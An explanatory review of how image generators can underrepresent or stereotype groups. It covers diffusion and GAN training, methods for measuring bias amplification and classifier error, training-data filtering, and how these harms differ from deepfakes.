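# Who image generators leave out, how they amplify bias, and how these harms compare with deepfakes

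## How image generators work and what can go wrong with who they show

An image generator is a computer program that makes new pictures, usually from a short written request called a prompt. Image generation was a niche research topic until about 2014, according to *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026), and is now widely used. Systems such as DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion turn a sentence into a picture that can pass for a photograph.

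Image generators can harm people in two different ways. They may show some groups rarely, never, or only as stereotypes. People can also use them to make deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, videos or recordings that falsely show a real person.

### Learning a distribution and drawing from it

A digital picture is a long list of numbers that give the brightness of each colour at each point. Almost all possible lists look like television static. Very few look like photographs, and some kinds of photograph are common while others are rare. A probability distribution over images describes how likely each kind is. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator as a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) that learns an approximation of the distribution behind its training images. Generating a picture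 means drawing a sample from that approximation, like drawing a card from a deck.

Suppose a group makes up 4% of the people in the training images. A generator that had learned the distribution perfectly would show a member of that group in about 4 of every 100 pictures of people. No step in the procedure compares that figure with the group's share of the real population.

### From noise to a picture

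Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) calls diffusion the field's dominant paradigm. The basic method comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which showed that it could produce high-quality images.

Training begins with damage. The procedure takes a photograph $x_0$, picks a step $t$ between 1 and 1,000 at random, and mixes in noise:

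$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a fresh grid of random numbers, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. The photograph looks faintly grainy at step 10 and is almost gone by step 1,000. The network receives the mixture and the step number and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between its estimate and the true noise, and repeats this with other photographs and steps.

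When the network estimates the noise, it also estimates the picture underneath. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is a blend of all the photographs that could be underneath, weighted by how likely each one is. When the picture is nearly all noise, the 4% group therefore makes up about 4% of the blend. This blending alone does not remove the group from the results, because each run starts from different noise and some runs move toward the rarer faces. A network with accurate estimates would still produce a face from the group 4% of the time.

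To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. It subtracts a small part of the noise that the network estimates, adds a little fresh randomness, and repeats this 1,000 times. Ho and colleagues looked at the unfinished pictures and found that large features appear first and details last. When they completed the same half-finished face several times, the results shared high-level attributes. So much of who appears in a picture seems to be fixed well before the final steps.

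The prompt enters through a second network, the text encoder, which turns the words into numbers that steer the denoising. The program then draws from a narrower distribution of images that match those words. The prompt "a photo of an engineer" is underspecified because it leaves the model to fill in the person's gender, race, age or disability. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* that an encoder that ties "doctor" mainly to men restricts the result before denoising begins.

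Smith and colleagues see another weak point in compression. To save computing power, many systems denoise a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end. They argue that this compression favours features common in the training data and may discard finer details, such as certain skin tones, which the final expansion cannot restore. They base this argument on how compression works, and it concerns how faithfully the system draws a person more than how often that person appears.

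Users and developers can also adjust how a model generates an image. Guidance makes a diffusion model follow the prompt more closely, which usually reduces variety. Truncation pulls a generator toward its average image, which raises quality but reduces variety.

### Why a rare group can shrink cheaply

One might expect training to protect the 4% group, and on paper it does. A standard way to fit a generator is to choose the settings that make the training images as probable as possible. Lai and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

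$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log p_{\text{data}}(x) - \log p_\phi(x)\right]$$

The first term is the log-probability of an image under the real distribution, the second is its log-probability under the model, and the average runs over real images. If the model gives zero probability to something that the data contain, the penalty is infinite, so the model can't omit it entirely.

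The penalty is small, however, when a model shrinks a group's share without reducing it to zero. If a model shows the group 1% of the time instead of 4% but is otherwise correct, the penalty is $0.04\log_2(0.04/0.01) + 0.96\log_2(0.96/0.99)$, or about 0.04 bits per image. Even if the group's share falls to one in a billion, which no user could tell from zero, the penalty is still under one bit per image.

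The 2020 model of Ho and colleagues needed up to 3.75 bits for each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32-pixel picture, or about 11,500 bits in all. The best rival in their comparison needed nearly 3,000 fewer. More than half of their model's bits went on details too fine to perceive. An error about who appears barely changes that total. They also got their best pictures from a simplified objective that departs from the strict measure, so even the rule against leaving groups out is looser in practice. The training objective does little to prevent a model from shrinking a group's share of its pictures, but only measurement can show whether a given model does so.

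*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the other design that matters here, the generative adversarial network, or GAN. One network turns random numbers into pictures while a second learns to distinguish those pictures from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. In theory, the first network eventually reproduces the training distribution exactly.

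In practice, the picture-making network can collapse into producing only a few kinds of image that the second network accepts as real, which Goodfellow and colleagues called "the Helvetica scenario". A milder and more general failure is mode dropping, in which a generator does not produce some kinds of image in its training data. The GAN objective does not rule this out even in theory. With an ideal second network, it measures the mismatch between the generated images and the training data on a scale from 0 to 1 bit, and leaving out a group that makes up 4% of the data raises the mismatch by about 0.02 bits.

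### Gaps, amplification and the choice of baseline

A representation gap is the difference between a group's share of a model's images and its share in a stated baseline, such as the training data or the population. Bias amplification is a narrower term for an imbalance that is larger in the model's outputs than in its training data. To see the difference, suppose the 4% group makes up 15% of the population.

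| Group's share of the model's images | Compared with the training data (4%) | Compared with the population (15%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | No gap: bias preserved | 11 points short |
| 1% | 3 points short: bias amplified | 14 points short |
| 0% | 4 points short: group dropped | 15 points short |

People argue about the top row. The model added no distortion, so an engineer could fairly call it accurate. But its pictures show the group at little more than a quarter of its real share, because the training data already underrepresented the group.

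Smith and colleagues found that researchers use more than one baseline. Some want outputs to match real-world statistics, which here would mean 15%. Others want an equal split regardless of those statistics, which would mean 20% for each of five groups. Neither figure follows from the mathematics. Smith and colleagues therefore distinguish "bias", which describes a disparity, from "fairness", which needs a standard to judge it by. They also use "amplification bias" for any shift away from the training proportions, so a model that raised the group from 4% to 15% would count as biased under their definition but not under the narrower one.

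The rows are hard for a user to tell apart. Someone who asks for four pictures will see nobody from the group 85% of the time if the group makes up 4% of the model's output, and 96% of the time if it makes up 1%. A few images without the group are therefore weak evidence that the model never shows it. At the 1% rate, an auditor needs about 300 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one member.

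Much of the technical literature studies rarity without reference to social groups. A low-density sample is an image of a kind that is rare in the data, whether or not it shows a member of a social minority. A photograph of a man taken from directly above may be a low-density sample, while a conventional studio portrait of someone from the 4% group may not be, if the data contain thousands of similar portraits. Findings about low-density samples therefore apply to minorities only to the extent that images of minorities are low-density samples.

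### When a skewed picture is a harm

It takes a further argument to call a measured gap a harm. The usual vocabulary for that argument dates from 2017. Kate Crawford lists the original statement as "The Problem With Bias: Allocative Versus Representational Harms in Machine Learning", which she presented with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach at that year's SIGCIS conference. Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, brought the distinction to a much larger audience that December in a keynote at the machine-learning conference NIPS.

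An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* reports Crawford's hypothetical example of bank software that repeatedly refuses mortgages to women. Crawford said a representational harm occurs when a system helps keep a group subordinate because of its members' identity, whether or not they are also denied a resource. Her examples included Google Photos labelling Black people as gorillas.

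Either kind of harm can lead to the other. Crawford cited work by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for names that sounded Black brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. The association is demeaning in itself, and somebody may also lose out on a job if an employer runs the search.

Here, representational harm means harm done by how a group is portrayed or by its absence, as distinct from the denial of a job, loan or service. Absence fits Crawford's phrase about subordination less well than a slur does, but the term covers several kinds of harm. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2022) identified four types in software that labels photographs. A group can also be portrayed badly even when it appears in the right number of pictures. For example, if the right number is 4 in 100, a model might show the group as people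 begging in all four.

Crawford asked the keynote audience whose idea of neutrality is at work, and whether neutral simply means the world as it stands. That question applies to both the 4% and the 15%. If past discrimination kept a group down to 2% of engineers, a generator that shows 2% reflects the workforce accurately but also repeats the result of that discrimination.

### Why deepfakes are a different kind of problem

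*DeepFake Detection by Analyzing Convolutional Traces* (2020) reports that many of the early deepfakes came from GANs. Diffusion models can make them too. Deepfakes use almost the same technology as ordinary image generation, but their harms are structured differently.

A representation gap is a property of many images taken together, such as a hundred pictures of engineers, compared with a baseline. A single deepfake can do harm, but it involves an identifiable victim and a user who intends or accepts that harm. The user supplies a name or photograph, asks for a false scene and shares the result. A representation gap can arise without such a user or victim. A teacher who wants a picture of an engineer for a worksheet means no harm, and nobody in the missing group can point to the worksheet as a false picture of themselves.

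Fixing one of these problems may therefore do nothing for the other. A generator that matched the population exactly could still fabricate a scene with a named politician, and one that blocked every request about a real person could still show the 4% group only 1% of the time.

In one paragraph of their 2020 paper, Ho and colleagues warned about both fake images of high-profile figures made for political purposes and biased datasets, whose skew would grow stronger if generated pictures spread across the internet. Later work tends to treat the two dangers separately. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) cover bias among the problems of models "used as intended by their developers" and leave deliberate misuse to a separate literature, although their survey includes a chapter on detecting AI-made content.

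Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, real or fabricated, made or shared without that person's consent. The category overlaps with deepfakes. A fabricated nude of a classmate is both, a leaked intimate photograph is only non-consensual intimate imagery, and a faked speech by a president is only a deepfake.

It is still unclear whether real models amplify the skew in their data or only reproduce it, at which step rare groups disappear, and whether attempts to correct the result work. It is also unclear how the images affect the people who see them, and whether lawmakers, AI labs and the public are right to treat deepfakes as more urgent than skewed representation.

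## Measuring whether a model amplifies bias

Suppose a model shows women in 10% of its pictures of engineers. That is about 40 percentage points below an equal split or women's share of the adult population. How far it falls below their share of the engineering workforce depends on the country and on which jobs count as engineering. Only a comparison with the training data can show amplification in the narrow sense, and its result depends on which training pictures a researcher picks.

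Many researchers compare generated images with labour statistics, which are public, whereas few companies publish their training data. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 audit by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of US workforce figures. The audit shows that the images differ from the workforce, but not whether the model or its data caused the difference. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to much of the discussion of amplification. If a model only copies the skew in its data, fixing the problem requires changing the data, but if the model adds skew of its own, the fault lies in training or in how the program draws its samples.

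A baseline also doesn't determine how large a gap is acceptable. Smith and colleagues found that most studies specify an ideal and measure how far models are from it, but set no threshold for passing.

### The formula and the engineer example

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, made the most careful comparison with training data so far. For each occupation they computed

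$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ is the percentage in the training images. Each term is a distance from an even split. $A$ is positive when the model's pictures are further from balance than its data, and negative when they are closer.

In their opening example, women appear in 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, so $A = 40 - 25 = 15$ points. The 25% combines two groups of training images. When the caption reveals the person's gender, through a word such as "female", a pronoun or a first name, 40% of the engineers are women, compared with 10% when it doesn't. The prompt "A photo of the face of an engineer" contains no such clue, so the second group is the closer match. Comparing the same generated images with that group gives $T = 10$ and $A = 40 - 40 = 0$.

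The paper's detailed results for engineers are more extreme than this example. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, women made up 20.6% of the sampled training images and between 0% and 2.6% of the generated ones, depending on the prompt. That is an amplification of 18 to 21 percentage points before any matching of captions.

The formula understates the change when a skew switches direction. Women appear in 30.2% of the training images of writers but in 73.3% of the generated images for one prompt. The share rose by 43 points, yet $A$ is only 3.5 because both figures are about equally far from 50%. Seshadri and colleagues therefore left such cases out of their averages. Five occupations, including dentist and author, switched direction for every prompt in both versions of the model, and the researchers could not explain why.

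### Sixty-two occupations in Stable Diffusion

The full study covered Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which were trained on the English part of LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images from the web. Seshadri and colleagues chose 62 occupations and wrote four short prompts for each, such as "A portrait photo of a lawyer" or "A photo of a lawyer at work". They generated 500 images from each prompt. As a baseline, they sampled 500 training images for each occupation, all with captions that named the occupation. They then used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to label the people in both sets as women or men.

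The table gives average amplification in percentage points. The rows use the same generated images and differ only in the choice of training images.

| Training images in the baseline | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Only captions without gender words or gendered names | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
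| Most similar captions, without gender words or names | 4.35 | 3.59 |

The second row falls because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the sample, 17.6% of mechanics were women, and captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. These rates imply that women make up about 9% of the mechanics whose captions don't state a gender. A model therefore learns what to associate with the word "mechanic" alone from a set of pictures that is more male than the full collection.

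For the third row, the researchers accounted for differences in meaning between captions and prompts by using software that scores how similar two texts are, and keeping the 500 captions most similar to each prompt. Some training captions for "president" described the heads of a business association and a cricket board, while the model generated images of national leaders, often American ones. The captions the researchers kept also mostly described national leaders.

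Seshadri and colleagues then used the training captions as prompts, generating ten images for each. Average amplification in version 1.4 fell to 0.68 points. That figure somewhat understates amplification, because many captions state the person's gender, and the model generated the stated gender 98% of the time. Captions that don't specify gender are a better test, and for these amplification was 2.05 points.

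Some amplification remains unexplained. Even with the closest captions and no gender words, amplification in version 1.4 was 8.72 points for the "portrait photo" prompt, against 1.11 for "photo of the face". The small amplification that remained with the training captions was also statistically distinguishable from zero. The text encoder, which Stable Diffusion takes from CLIP, may be one cause. CLIP's training data are not public, so outsiders cannot check how much skew it adds.

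This explanation doesn't help a user who types "an engineer" and gets almost no women. Most people write short prompts, which resemble the training captions that don't mention gender. The model may accurately reflect the images with those captions and still show far fewer women than the full set of engineer pictures contains. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble real prompts. Their explanation is easily lost when others cite the result. Smith and colleagues' survey, for example, cites the drop from 25% to 10% as amplification without mentioning the matched captions.

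Other comparisons with LAION suggest a similar pattern, though less precisely. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich et al., 2023) selected pictures from the training data by how well the image matched the prompt, not by caption. It found that Stable Diffusion's output was on average further from gender balance than those pictures, but occupations varied widely, and some were closer to balance in the output.

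Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelling almost 200 million people in a smaller LAION collection. They counted how often women and men appeared with each of several thousand words for social roles and traits. A straight-line fit on those counts accounted for about 64% of the variation in gender skew between words in Stable Diffusion's images. This is good evidence that the data drive much of the skew, but it does not show whether the model amplifies it, because a model that doubled every imbalance in its data would also fit a straight line perfectly. The researchers could not draw conclusions about race because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

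### Models without prompts

If mismatched captions cause much of the apparent amplification, a model with no captions should show less of it. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models that take no prompt. They trained some on CelebA, which contains over 200,000 celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no labels each, and others on DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs. They generated 10,000 images without guidance at each stage of training. They used the same classifier to label those images and real photographs held back from training, and compared how often each attribute appeared.

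For clear-cut attributes, such as eyeglasses or a hat, the lowest average shift was 0.71 percentage points on CelebA and 0.98 on DeepFashion. For attributes on a spectrum, such as smiling or looking young, it was 3.25 points on CelebA and 4.73 on DeepFashion.

The difference comes largely from where the classifier's cut-off is. A classifier gives each face a score for "young" and labels the face young if the score is above the cut-off. If many faces score close to the cut-off, a slight change in the generated faces moves many of them across it. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and a change in the images shifts the whole curve by a tenth of a standard deviation. The same shift changes the measured share of young faces by 4 points if the cut-off is in the middle of the curve, but by about 0.6 points if it is two standard deviations out.

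Zhang and colleagues sorted the attributes into the two classes by this same property, so "clear-cut" describes the classifier's scores, not the attribute itself. Pale skin was classed as clear-cut, for example, although few people would call skin tone a yes-or-no attribute. The larger shifts for spectrum attributes therefore partly follow from how the researchers defined that class.

The results still suggest that a diffusion network with nothing steering it reproduces the proportions in its data fairly well, but they come from two narrow datasets, and the averages could hide a lot. A shift of 0.71 points hardly matters to a group with a 40% share, but it could eliminate one with a 0.7% share from the output. The measure also ignores direction, so a shift toward balance counts the same as a shift away from it.

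The type and size of model also mattered. A GAN had larger shifts than the largest diffusion model, although their image quality scores were about equal, and a small diffusion model also had larger shifts than the largest one. But GANs do not always amplify bias. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) tested two GANs trained on a version of CelebA and found both less biased than their training data. Amplification can also vary within a single trained model. Roos and colleagues could raise or lower it by changing only the sampler settings.

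### Errors in the labels

Almost all these counts depend on software that looks at a person and assigns a gender or race. Teo and colleagues asked how much the software's mistakes matter, and paid people to label thousands of generated faces by hand for comparison. If a group's true share is $p$, the expected measured share is

$$\hat{p} = p\,\alpha_0 + (1-p)(1-\alpha_1)$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the chance that the classifier labels a member of the group correctly and $\alpha_1$ is the chance that it labels anyone else correctly. The first term counts the members it recognises, and the second counts the outsiders it mistakes for members.

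Even an accurate classifier can mismeasure the share of women in a model's output. Women made up 64.2% of the faces in one GAN's output by hand count, but 61.0% according to a classifier with an average accuracy of about 97%. For Stable Diffusion, CLIP averaged 98.7% accuracy but classified 20.3% of the images for one prompt as women, when the true figure was 18.6%. Earlier papers reported fairness improvements of between 0.3% and 2.4%. These are smaller than the smallest error Teo and colleagues found for the GANs, about 5% of the true share, so some of the reported progress may be measurement error.

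The problem is much worse for a small group. If a group's true share is 1% and a classifier is right 98% of the time for members and non-members alike, it finds nearly all the members but also mislabels 2% of the other 99%, so it reports a share of about 3%. If the model stopped showing the group altogether, the classifier would still report 2%, and an auditor could conclude that the group appeared more often than its 1% share would predict.

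Anyone who knows the error rates can solve the equation for $p$:

$$p = \frac{\hat{p} - (1-\alpha_1)}{\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1}$$

With this correction, Teo and colleagues reduced the measurement errors for Stable Diffusion to less than 2% of the true share. The correction depends on accurate estimates of the classifier's error rates, which researchers usually measure on real photographs. When a group makes up only 1% of the images, a small mistake in estimating how often the classifier wrongly places other people in that group can cause an error larger than the group's true share.

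Classifier errors matter less when comparing training images with generated ones. If the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates on both sets, the false positives cancel, and the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by $\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1$. At 98% accuracy, this shrinks the difference by only 4%. Zhang and colleagues used one classifier on both sets for this reason. Seshadri and colleagues did the same, and had seven people check 200 images. CLIP's labels matched the majority's on 98% of them. Labelling errors are therefore unlikely to have produced the fall from 12.57 to 0.68 points.

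This kind of accuracy measures whether the software agrees with how people perceive a face, not with how the person in a photograph would describe themselves. A person in a generated image has no identity to check the label against. A classifier with only two genders can't count non-binary people.

Race is even harder to label. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 images from LAION by race or ethnicity, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The two people's agreement with each other was 0.654, and the software's agreement with them was 0.638. Better software would not help much, because the people disagreed too. They disagreed most about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who looked East Asian or Southeast Asian. The software also marked more than half of all the people in the collection as unclear. The reported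 share of a small ethnic group can therefore change a good deal with the labelling rule, even when the images stay the same.

### Why good scores can hide a missing group

When developers compare image models, they rarely count how often each group appears. They usually report general scores for quality and variety, which can be high even when groups appear in the wrong proportions.

The best-known quality score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A pre-trained network turns each picture into a list of numbers. FID summarises each set of pictures, real and generated, by the average of those numbers and how they vary together, then measures the distance between the two summaries. A group that makes up 1% of the pictures contributes about 1% of the average, so FID may barely change if the generator leaves that group out. On DeepFashion, Zhang and colleagues saw the quality scores improve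 throughout training, while the shifts in attributes stopped improving after about 200,000 steps.

Because FID combines realism and variety in a single number, researchers also report precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall in the region occupied by real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall in the region occupied by generated ones. Researchers usually map each region by drawing a sphere around every picture in the set, reaching to one of its nearest neighbours. A picture counts as inside the region if it falls within any sphere, no matter how many others lie nearby. A few generated faces from a rare group can therefore be enough to place many real members of that group inside the generated region.

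Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, used pictures of the ten handwritten digits to simulate a model that increasingly favoured zeros. Recall did not reflect the loss of variety until zeros made up over 90% of the pictures. In a similar test, Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, found that standard precision and recall did not change until the other digits had vanished completely.

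Naeem and colleagues proposed a replacement called coverage, which draws the spheres around the real pictures and measures the share of spheres that contain at least one generated picture. In their tests, coverage fell steadily as variety declined. But it is an average over all the real pictures, so losing a 1% group entirely can lower it by only about one percentage point. With the settings they recommend, even a perfect model scores about 97%, so a reader would have little reason to notice a score of 96%.

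In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) ran simple tests of coverage and eleven similar scores on artificial data. Coverage passed two tests for mode dropping but failed a third that also included invented kinds of image. Every score failed when two sets of data differed greatly in one dimension and matched in many others. A skewed set of portraits may be similar, with the right lighting, poses and backgrounds but the wrong mix of people. Räisä and colleagues concluded that none of the scores can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. Their tests used simple mathematical distributions, so real pictures might be easier in some respects, but the researchers expected real data to combine several of the difficulties.

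### How many pictures an audit needs

Counting people directly avoids this problem but requires many images. If a group's true share is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent images include nobody from it is $(1-p)^n$. If the share is 1%, a set of 100 images will include nobody from the group 37% of the time. An auditor who sees no members in 100 images can say with 95% confidence only that the true share is below about 3%.

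Measuring a small group's share takes more images than detecting the group. Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 images for each occupation and prompt. In a sample that size, a 1% group should appear about five times, but chance alone could produce anywhere from one to ten appearances, or a measured share of 0.2% to 2%. Five hundred images are enough to study women and men in most occupations, but far too few for a rare ethnic group within one occupation. With 10,000 images, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, the margin of error for a 1% group narrows to about 0.2 percentage points.

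Suppose a model cuts a group's share of images from 1% in the training data to 0.5% in its output. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level, an auditor needs about 4,700 usable images from the model and as many from the training data. Testing 62 occupations this way takes about 290,000 generated images, with one prompt per occupation.

An audit has to generate more pictures than it counts, because it discards those its software can't label. Girrbach and colleagues allowed up to 500 attempts per word to collect 100 pictures that each showed exactly one person whose gender the software could label. Discarding the rest makes the counts cleaner, but it also removes people whose appearance doesn't fit the categories, some of whom may belong to the groups the audit is trying to find.

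## How groups are lost when training data are collected and filtered

In the running example, a group makes up 15% of the population but only 4% of the training images. Part of this gap arises because few pictures of the group reach the web with usable captions, and the rest arises when developers clean the data.

### What reaches the web with a caption

Most large open collections start with Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied public web pages since 2008. A program searches the pages for images that come with alt-text, a short description meant mainly for blind readers. An image without alt-text can't enter the collection. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text. Site owners also write many of the descriptions to attract search engines, and these may barely describe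 the picture.

*Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) examines who remains in the dataset, using a sample of about a million links from its English and multilingual parts. Only 46% of the links still led to the original image. The researchers ran two face-analysis programs on the 79,902 usable faces. One program classed 57% to 61% of the faces as male, and the other more than 70%. Both classed 50% to 60% as White and placed many of the faces between ages 20 and 39. Women were more common among the young faces and men among the older ones, so a model trained on these data gets relatively few images of older women. The exact shares are uncertain, because even the program that classified race more accurately was right for only 75% of non-White faces, compared with 94% of White faces.

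A group can also be present in the data but paired with a narrow set of words. Girrbach and colleagues examined pictures in the smaller LAION-400M whose captions contained crime-related words. People who looked Middle Eastern had about three times their usual share of these pictures, and people who looked Black had about one and a half times theirs.

Many developers then keep only the English captions. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe a new open training set that leaves out the non-English part of LAION. They argue that translation covers other languages more reliably than noisy alt-text does. But translating the captions of an English collection adds no photographs from the places where people speak those languages.

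*No Filter* (2024) compared two picture-recognition models, one trained on a billion images with English captions and the other on a billion images from around the world with translated captions. The global model did better on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes at different income levels, scoring 48.3% against 46.1%. On ImageNet, the standard test, it scored slightly lower, 66.3% against 67.0%. A developer who relied on the standard test would choose the English data. Image generators learn from the same kind of collection, though the experiment didn't include them.

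Adding languages only partly helps. Dominguez-Catena's team found that LAION's multilingual part had somewhat more racial diversity and more older people, but an even larger male majority.

### Filters that check the caption

Web captions are often wrong, so developers use CLIP to discard image-caption pairs that don't match. CLIP turns the image and the caption into two lists of numbers, and the filter keeps the pair if the lists are similar enough. LAION's developers used this method, as did those of DataComp, a research benchmark for building training sets. DataComp's standard recipe keeps the best-matching 30% of pairs. Hong and colleagues applied that recipe to 12.8 million pairs and compared the data before and after filtering.

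English captions made up 35.5% of a sample of the original data, and 48% of them passed the CLIP filter. These figures imply that only about 20% of the other captions passed, and that English grew to about 57% of what was left. CLIP learned from English captions, so an accurate caption in Bengali can get a low score. Websites from non-Western countries also had lower pass rates. This difference sometimes persisted among English captions, though it was smaller.

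The researchers then ran face-analysis software on about 11,000 pictures that each showed one face. Pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards, so women's share fell from 41% to 38%. Hong's team calls this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removes a larger fraction of a group that was already smaller. Pictures of women in their sixties passed the filter less often than pictures of men the same age, but pictures of boys passed less often than pictures of girls. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed much less often than captions with other identity words.

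Race did not follow the same pattern. When the researchers grouped faces by their similarity to a reference set, Black faces had the highest pass rate, followed by Latino, White and Asian faces. So this filter doesn't always remove a larger share of the rarer group. The training set loses pictures of a group with a low pass rate whatever the cause, but Hong's team cautions that the cause may be poor alt-text on the source websites rather than anything CLIP has learned about the group's members.

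Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) found that quality filters can reduce the representation of some cultures even in a collection of 100 billion image-text pairs.

### Filters that score how good a picture looks

Developers also select training images for attractiveness, and many use the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that estimates how people would rate an image on a scale of 1 to 10. Stability AI used images selected this way to train the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces the ratings behind the program to an English-language photography contest site and to AI enthusiasts. In one of the program's three data sources, the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings.

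Taylor's team studied an aesthetic-score cut-off of 6.5, which researchers often use to select high-quality images and which keeps about 625,000 of 1.2 billion. Among the images kept, captions mentioned women more often than chance would predict, and men or LGBTQ+ people less often. "Woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 captions, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9 and "non-binary" in none. An aesthetic filter can therefore raise women's share of the data while a caption filter lowers it. Taylor's team connects the preference for women to the male gaze in Western art, so a larger share does not necessarily mean a better portrayal.

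The team also scored almost 250,000 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. No Islamic work reached 6.5, nor did any from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. The researchers see an imperial taste in these scores. But none of the 30,011 Greek and Roman works reached 6.5 either, while 60 Asian works did, largely because the program rated Japanese prints highly. Part of the pattern is probably due to the program scoring flat, realistic pictures higher than photographs of objects.

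Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested the effect of skin tone by lightening and darkening the skin in 210 photographs of real faces. The LAION program tended to score both the lighter and darker versions below the originals. When Xu repeatedly picked the highest-scoring of four versions, average skin tone did not shift measurably. This is good evidence that the program doesn't simply reward light skin. It doesn't contradict Taylor's findings, because changing the lightness of the skin doesn't change the person's hair, features or caption.

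MONET shows how much these quality rules can remove. Its makers began with about 2.8 billion images from LAION and a similar collection called COYO. They discarded images smaller than 512 by 512 pixels or with an aesthetic score below 5, which left about 91 million, or 3%. Safety filters then removed only about 2% of the combined pool. In the finished set, Aubin and colleagues found a rough balance of men and women, but mostly European and North American settings, few children or elderly people, and too little of both the lightest and the darkest skin. They attribute most of the skew to the original sources, but an audit of the finished set can't measure how much the filters added.

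Much less is known about disability. Hong's team, for example, searched captions for words about gender, sexuality, race and religion, but not disability.

### The DALL·E 2 safety filter

Safety filters remove sexual or violent pictures from training data so that a model is less able to produce such images when users ask for them. To test whether this works, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same model on sets with different shares of unsafe images. The share of outputs that were unsafe was 16.6% with no unsafe images in the training data and 26.4% when they made up 9.6% of it. Nine in ten of the test prompts were deliberate attempts to get unsafe images. Filtering caused no measurable loss on three standard quality scores, but one of them, FID, barely changes when a small group disappears.

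In 2022, OpenAI described how it had prepared the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. It trained classifiers to recognise sexual and violent images and set them to catch nearly all of these, even if they also removed many harmless ones. The company reasoned that teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

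To check how filtering out sexual images had affected representation, the company trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the full data produced more men than women, while the copy trained on the filtered data produced almost only men. Filtering had also made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in captions, compared with 6% for the word "man".

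One of the two causes OpenAI suspected was that women appear in sexual contexts on the web more often than men, so even an accurate filter would remove more pictures of women. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, found support for this in LAION-400M, where searches for words such as "Latina" and "Desi" repeatedly returned sexual images.

The other suspected cause was that the classifiers were biased and flagged harmless pictures of women. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, later showed that other classifiers do this. They ran three on everyday photographs. On one collection, a classifier that LAION supplies with its data wrongly flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of the pictures of men. It also flagged young adults more often than older people, and lighter skin more often than darker. In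 one example, it reacted to a woman's face although a man beside her was showing far more skin.

The other two classifiers had smaller gaps. The one built into Stable Diffusion wrongly flagged 5.5% of the women and 4.1% of the men in the same photographs, and it treated women and men almost equally on a second collection. So whether a safety filter removes many more women than men depends on the classifier. Text filters can have the same fault. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared seven methods for removing harmful documents and found a systematic negative effect on women.

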